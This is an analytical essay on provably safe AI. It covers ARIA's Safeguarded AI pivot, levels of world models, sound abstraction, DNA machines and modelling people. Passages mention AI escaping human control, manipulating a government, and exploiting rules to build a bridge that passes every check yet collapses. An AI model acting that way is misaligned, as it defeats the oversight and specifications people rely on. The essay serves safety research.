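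Amdahl's law describes how long a single project takes. If a company has many modelling projects that all share one test track, and the track is already fully booked, faster modelling doesn't raise the number of projects the company finishes each year. Its engineers would just wait longer for the track.

The comparison with software is imperfect and could make the expected speedup look too large or too small. Physical projects have bottlenecks that most software doesn't. A train controller needs track tests and approval before it can be used, while a programmer can usually publish a program immediately and repair it later. But many programs on GitHub are experiments that nobody intended to release, and a railway that has ordered a controller will want the project finished. Proof checkers also do some of the checking that programmers would otherwise do by reading each other's code.

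The number of users also matters less for a train controller. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in app stores but no rise in total use, possibly because the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. A controller with one committed buyer doesn't depend on attracting more users.

Demirer and colleagues caution that their numbers may not apply outside software. The numbers may also go out of date quickly. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect on commits rose sharply after the release of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Earlier evidence was mixed. Becker and colleagues (2025), whose randomized trial Demirer and colleagues cite, found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower. The 30% is therefore best read as a warning that a large gain in one step can nearly disappear by the end, not as a forecast for brakes or trains.

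### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has had to decide which parts of this work need public money. A notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement website, describes the original plan for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which had three strands:

- Tooling: a common language and platform for storing models and checking certificates.
- Machine learning: AI that helps experts build mathematical models of complicated real-world systems, and that trains autonomous systems.
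- Applications: trials in critical cyber-physical systems.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organization for the machine-learning strand. It stopped the selection in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought it more likely than not that he would select no team, because he now expected many of the required capabilities to arrive soon "by default". ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling.

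The applications strand had already begun. ARIA (2024) planned a first phase of £5.4 million and a second of £8.4 million. Nine teams took part in the first phase. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes one of their projects, SAGEflex, which aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries to help balance Britain's power grid. Learning programs can do this in principle, but grid operators haven't adopted them because they lack safety guarantees.

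ARIA later cancelled the second phase. It allowed the nine projects to run to their planned end and considered extending a few. In May 2026 it opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections on which power grids and water systems now depend.

ARIA and its programme directors give several reasons for these changes:

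- Speed. Dalrymple expects AI to change society sooner than he used to, so the programme has to make a difference sooner, and he says that "feedback loops in information technology are much faster".
- Security. AI is making cyberattacks cheaper and giving more people the ability to carry them out.
- Access to AI. The physical applications were also meant to demonstrate a safer way of using powerful AI, which would act only through a "gatekeeper" that demands proofs. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and Ammann reports that this assumption proved false. She also thinks that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

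Feedback comes faster in the cybersecurity projects, which are planned in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving its properties, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and a week of review follows. If AI reduced the first six weeks to nothing, a cycle would still take two weeks, so it could become at most four times as fast. Teams may need longer than planned, but it would still be hard to fit a new train controller, a track test and a review into eight weeks.

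Faster work isn't necessarily cheaper. ARIA expects each team of two to four people to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. Over 15 months, or about eight cycles, that is up to £1.6 million, roughly half of a typical project's funding.

ARIA's decision is some evidence that feedback is slower in physical projects, because Dalrymple and Ammann know the field well and had money to spend on it. But their preference for software doesn't show how much slower physical work is, and they didn't cite a failure of formal modelling on a power grid or a supply chain as a reason. The end of the machine-learning strand also doesn't show that AI can already build good physical models. Dalrymple was predicting that the capabilities would come, and only 6% of the results were acceptable in Yin and colleagues' 2026 test of flow simulations.

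ARIA's deadlines also favour quick results. The programme ends in 2027, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that programme directors usually serve for three years because a fixed term creates urgency. A railway that will use a controller for decades can wait longer for evidence. Ammann still lists physical systems, including energy, transport and medical devices, among the later targets, and leaves open whether progress in AI will justify another call for applications in 2027.

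## How far formal modelling can reach beyond engineered machines

The physical systems on Ammann's list of later targets, such as vehicles and medical devices, are machines that people designed. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose formal models of things that nobody designed. The first of their eight example projects, translating a program from one language into another, needs a world model that describes only the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. But another project, an AI system that diagnoses diseases, needs a model of the human body, and the last is a "climate agent" that would propose ways to stabilize the climate without harming ecosystems.

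### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. Applied to cars and trains, their levels look like this:

- Level 0: no world model. A neural network learns to drive from recordings, and any assumptions about roads are hidden in the recordings.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read, such as a network that predicts the next camera image.
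- Level 2: a learning program that proposes many possible models and gives each a probability. Engineers can check whether it takes the textbook braking equation seriously enough.
- Level 3: models that say what causes what, with probabilities where needed, and that human experts have fully audited. AI may have helped write them.
- Level 4: models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics.
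- Level 5: no world model, because the safety property holds in every possible world. An example is "this program never requests more than full braking".

Level 5 can't be wrong about the world, but few useful properties hold in every possible world. For example, "the train stops in time" is false in a world where brakes don't work.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that hand-built models would reach Level 4 or 5, but this seems too generous by their own definitions. Experts can audit the freight-train model line by line, which fits Level 3, but its resistance formula contains four experimental constants that nobody has derived from fundamental physics.

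### What makes an abstraction sound

A simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if it allows everything that the detailed one can do. Take a car that brakes at between 4 and 6 m/s², and look at it once a second. The simple model replaces the exact speed with one of three states: fast (above 10 m/s and up to 20), slow (above 0 and up to 10) and stopped. The car loses 4 to 6 m/s each second until it stops, so the simple model needs these rules:

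- A fast car is fast or slow a second later.
- A slow car is slow or stopped a second later.
- A stopped car stays stopped.

If the modeller left "fast" out of the first rule, the abstraction would be unsound, because a car at 20 m/s is still travelling at 14 m/s or more a second later.

Let f be one step of the detailed system, g one step of the simple model, and a the translation from detailed states to simple ones. The abstraction is sound if every result of applying f and then a is also a possible result of applying a and then g. Dalrymple and colleagues use a definition that also allows random steps.

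Any property that holds for every run of the simple model therefore holds for the car. For example, the car never goes from fast to stopped within a second. But we can't use the three-state model to prove that the car ever stops, because it allows a fast car to stay fast forever. We can prove it with a finer model that has twenty speed bands, each 1 m/s wide. The car drops at least four bands every second, so it stops within five seconds. A sound abstraction can still be too coarse to be useful, but a finer one takes more computation.

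A computer can check a proof of soundness because soundness is a relation between two mathematical descriptions, but conformance between a model and a real brake always remains a hypothesis. Level 4 is attractive because, if a proof connected the braking model to the laws of physics, the team would need evidence only for those laws and for what the car and road are made of.

The evidence for the laws of physics is extremely good. Chemical bonds involve energies below about 10 electronvolts, and physicists have tested their theories in accelerators at energies ten billion times higher. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories seem completely accurate within certain limits, and that the safety specification can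 require the system to stay within those limits. Their answer is convincing for ordinary machines, since replacing Newton's mechanics with relativity changes a freight train's calculated stopping distance by less than the width of an atom.

Computation is a much bigger obstacle, and Dalrymple and colleagues call its complexity immense. They suggest building models in layers, as when scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. For the braking car, the layers would have to run from atoms through rubber and wet asphalt up to b, which engineers instead measure on a track.

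### The case for modelling almost everything

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) claims that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems, then define exact limits on what may happen in them. It relies on proof because even a superintelligent AI can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Its main tool is the "provable contract", secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it permits an action. For example, a chip would run only programs that come with a safety proof, and a plane would not fly into a building.

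Tegmark and Omohundro apply this approach to a terrorist group that tries to use AI to design a virus and drones to release it. The design program would produce only things that are provably safe for humans, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus, and the drones would not spread it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI at the time lacked some of the abilities this would take, but expected it to gain them soon. AI has since become far better at theorem proving, which is what they had in mind.

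An earlier plan of Dalrymple's, which Kolly and Segerie describe in an explanation he proofread, depended on modelling an even larger part of the world. Language models close to human ability would turn scientific knowledge into one formal model covering many scales, and people would check it line by line. The model would include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion if a robot did a chemistry experiment, but it would leave out the molecules when representing an empty room.

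The plan depends on what Dalrymple calls the scientific sufficiency hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, such a model can be accurate enough that behaviour verified inside it carries over to the real world, and can require little enough computation that an AI system can train in it. He agrees that this would be one of the largest scientific projects in history, but thinks it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

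Kolly and Segerie list reasons for doubt. Much scientific knowledge isn't in a form that a computer can run, and simulating even one room molecule by molecule would take too much computation. It is also unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilization the model would need to include. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (davidad is Dalrymple's online name) rejects the hypothesis mainly because of the computation it would require, and asks how the plan would handle robots that do household chores.

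### Known laws and usable models

Sceptics object that biology and society have no complete set of rules that a proof could start from. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus can take weeks or years to cause harm.

Even with complete rules, we can't predict what a system will do without knowing its starting state. A doctor with a perfect theory of chemistry would still have to measure what is in a particular patient's cells. When Google and Harvard scientists mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the result filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

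Supporters reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything those laws allow. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring stays constant. This is enough to limit how far the weight can swing, without calculating its path. The braking car's invariant works the same way. Supporters also point out that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, so they can write a simple program with a proof instead of trying to prove that an arbitrary one is safe.

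Critics of this reply accept the laws but doubt that they lead to usable models. Engineers use different approximations for friction, optical fibres and semiconductors, and fill the gaps with measurements. Someone who knew only quantum field theory would probably not have predicted the many kinds of ice that water forms under high pressure.

Physicists can calculate some properties of materials from quantum mechanics without adjusting any numbers to match experiments. But one standard method consistently underestimates the band gaps of semiconductors (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current). Physicists can correct for this error, but a safety proof would need a guaranteed limit on its size.

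The two sides are partly answering different questions. The physical laws may well be complete for everything that happens on a railway, but the constants in a train's model still come from test runs. A safety case depends on those constants, so for now the critics are right about the practical question. Better AI could derive more of the constants from theory, but there is no sign yet of anyone doing this for properties such as the grip of a worn tyre.

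The argument from design is stronger, since it explains why bridges rarely fall down. Engineers follow rules based on theory and long experience, and a proof checker could confirm that a bridge design obeys every one of them. But these rules were written for designers who want the bridge to stand. A hostile designer, or an AI system searching for the cheapest design the rules permit, could find a bridge that satisfies them all and still collapses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have similarly broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents, which can't happen in the usual model of a memory chip.

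It is also hard to know how much detail a model needs. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six people. In a circuit diagram of the ship, power sources don't fail, so a proof based on the diagram would have missed the danger. A model of every atom would include the failure, but no computer could run it. Engineers use a level of detail between these two, with a list of parts that might fail and a failure rate for each. A proof can show that the ship survives every failure on the list, for example because tugs accompany it past the bridge. Engineers have to judge from experience whether the list is complete.

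### Safe DNA and a safe DNA machine

Much of the disagreement about DNA comes from confusing two very different guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues include among their example projects an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. This guarantee requires a model of how molecules cause disease, and the sceptics' figures about cells and bodies are strong evidence against its feasibility.

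Dalrymple and colleagues propose a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. In one version, it would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from a regulator. The proof would then be about a computer that checks signatures rather than about the human body, so it looks much more achievable. The machine would stop a stranger from ordering smallpox, but the regulator could still sign a sequence that turns out to be dangerous.

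A buyer would also want to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys the machine needs to work. These would help against someone who opens the case later, but they wouldn't reveal a fault built in at the factory. An inspector who took the machine apart to look for such a fault might learn how to defeat its protections.

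### Nondeterminism that is too wide

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose to use nondeterminism instead, meaning that the model allows for a range of possible actions without predicting which one a person will take. In chess, for example, a player who finds a checkmate in two moves doesn't need a theory of the opponent's mind, because the rules allow only a few replies and every one of them loses.

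Drivers have no such short list of moves. Suppose the model allows every other driver to steer anywhere the car can physically go, and the specification says that our car must never be in a collision. A car passes at 20 m/s, 1.5 metres to one side. If it can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it can reach us in under 0.9 seconds. We can't rule this out by braking or driving on. Being parked doesn't help either, because a car that pulls away at 2 m/s² moves only 75 centimetres in that time. No action, including doing nothing, is provably safe, so a verifier that requires a proof would reject them all.

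The modeller can restore the proof by assuming that other drivers stay in their lanes. Most do, nearly all the time, but the proof now depends on an assumption about people that can be false, and the modeller has to use traffic data to estimate how often it fails. The modeller could also weaken the specification to "our car never causes a collision", which requires a formal definition of "cause". Dalrymple and colleagues cite proposed definitions but say that such terms are not easy to formalize in general.

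### Uncertainty that grows

A second reply to the sceptics is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. This is correct, but including uncertainty weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how errors grow.

If the braking car's deceleration b lies between 4 and 6 m/s², the largest value is 1.5 times the smallest, and the longest stopping distance is also 1.5 times the shortest. Now consider an epidemic with 100 cases in which each infected person infects R others, where R lies between 1 and 1.5. The largest R is again 1.5 times the smallest, but that factor multiplies with each round of infection, so the tenth round brings between 100 and about 5,800 new cases. A hospital that needs a guarantee would have to prepare for the highest number, which is about 58 times the lowest.

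Kolly and Segerie also acknowledge that the mathematics in Dalrymple's plan can handle a market crash of unknown probability but not an event that nobody has imagined.

### Does a dangerous AI prove that good models exist?

Dalrymple and colleagues give the boldest reply. In many of the scenarios that worry them most, an AI system escapes human control and reliably carries out complicated plans. They infer that if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

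There is something to this. An AI system that could reliably manipulate a government would have to predict how officials react, so at least some predictive knowledge of officials would exist. But the inference has gaps:

- An attacker needs one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. A burglar only has to know about one unlocked window.
- An attacker can correct mistakes along the way. Someone who guesses passwords doesn't need a model that predicts the right one.
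- The AI system's knowledge may exist only as billions of numbers in a neural network, which would put it at Level 1.
- Some harm comes from bad models. An AI system that misjudges a power grid can black out a city by accident.

The reply therefore works best against the claim that the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict. It gives little reason to think that people could write down and audit a model good enough for a proof.

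Dalrymple and colleagues add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it either. They may be right about guarantees, but people often rely on weaker evidence. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs after clinical trials without a complete model of the body.

### From trains to people

Four examples show how the conditions for formal modelling get worse as people become more important to the outcome.

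| System | Known laws | Available data | Possible experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Mechanics, with a few measured constants | Speed and position throughout every trip | Braking tests, repeated as often as needed |
| Power grid | Laws of circuits and generators, but none for demand | Constant measurements, but few large blackouts | Tests of components and small faults |
| Epidemic | Equations for spread, with rates that depend on behaviour | Late and incomplete case counts | Trials of vaccines and treatments, but no deliberate outbreaks |
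| Human behaviour | None that reliably predict what a person will do | Plenty, mostly from past conditions | Short studies with volunteers |

Trains are unusually easy to model formally because they run on rails. Worden (2026) points out in *AI and World Models* that a locomotive very rarely leaves the rails, so its safety case doesn't need to cover streets, fields and beaches.

The power grid is harder to model because people decide when to use electricity. When millions of households act independently, their choices mostly average out, and an operator can put fairly tight limits on total demand. This fails when they act together. If one price signal switches on a million 7-kilowatt car chargers, they draw 7 gigawatts, about as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. A project such as SAGEflex, which aims to coordinate millions of devices, could bring demand under control but could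 also cause this kind of jump. Its designers can at least write rules for the devices, so it looks feasible to prove that the software never switches on more than a certain number at once, without modelling how the owners behave.

The basic equations for an epidemic are simple and scientists have used them for a long time, but the rates in them are hard to determine. Two versions of the dengue model matched the same recorded cases but predicted different effects from an intervention, and health officials can't rerun the outbreak to find out which is right. People also react to forecasts, whereas a train's brakes don't. If a forecast of 5,800 cases persuades people to stay at home, there will be fewer cases, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about what would have happened otherwise.

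This problem arises throughout human behaviour. Worden argues that a world model meant to veto an AI system's harmful actions must cover the social world as well as physics, because AI actions have unforeseen consequences in both. He also wants the model written in ordinary software or symbolic rules, so that people can prove things about it. The first demand is reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet both.

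Dalrymple and colleagues would combine strong models of the engineered parts with weaker models of people. This works when people affect the system in only a few ways. The ACAS X proofs represent the pilot as a delay of a few seconds and a range of accelerations, both of which researchers can measure. A chatbot, however, affects people through anything it might say. Whether its advice harms someone can depend on that person's health, family, job and mood. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

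A crude physical limit can sometimes protect people without a model of their behaviour. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example that keeping sound below 80 decibels protects a listener's hearing, even if nobody understands music. A loudspeaker could come with a proof that it respects this limit. Nobody has found a comparable numerical limit for the harm that a chatbot's advice can do.
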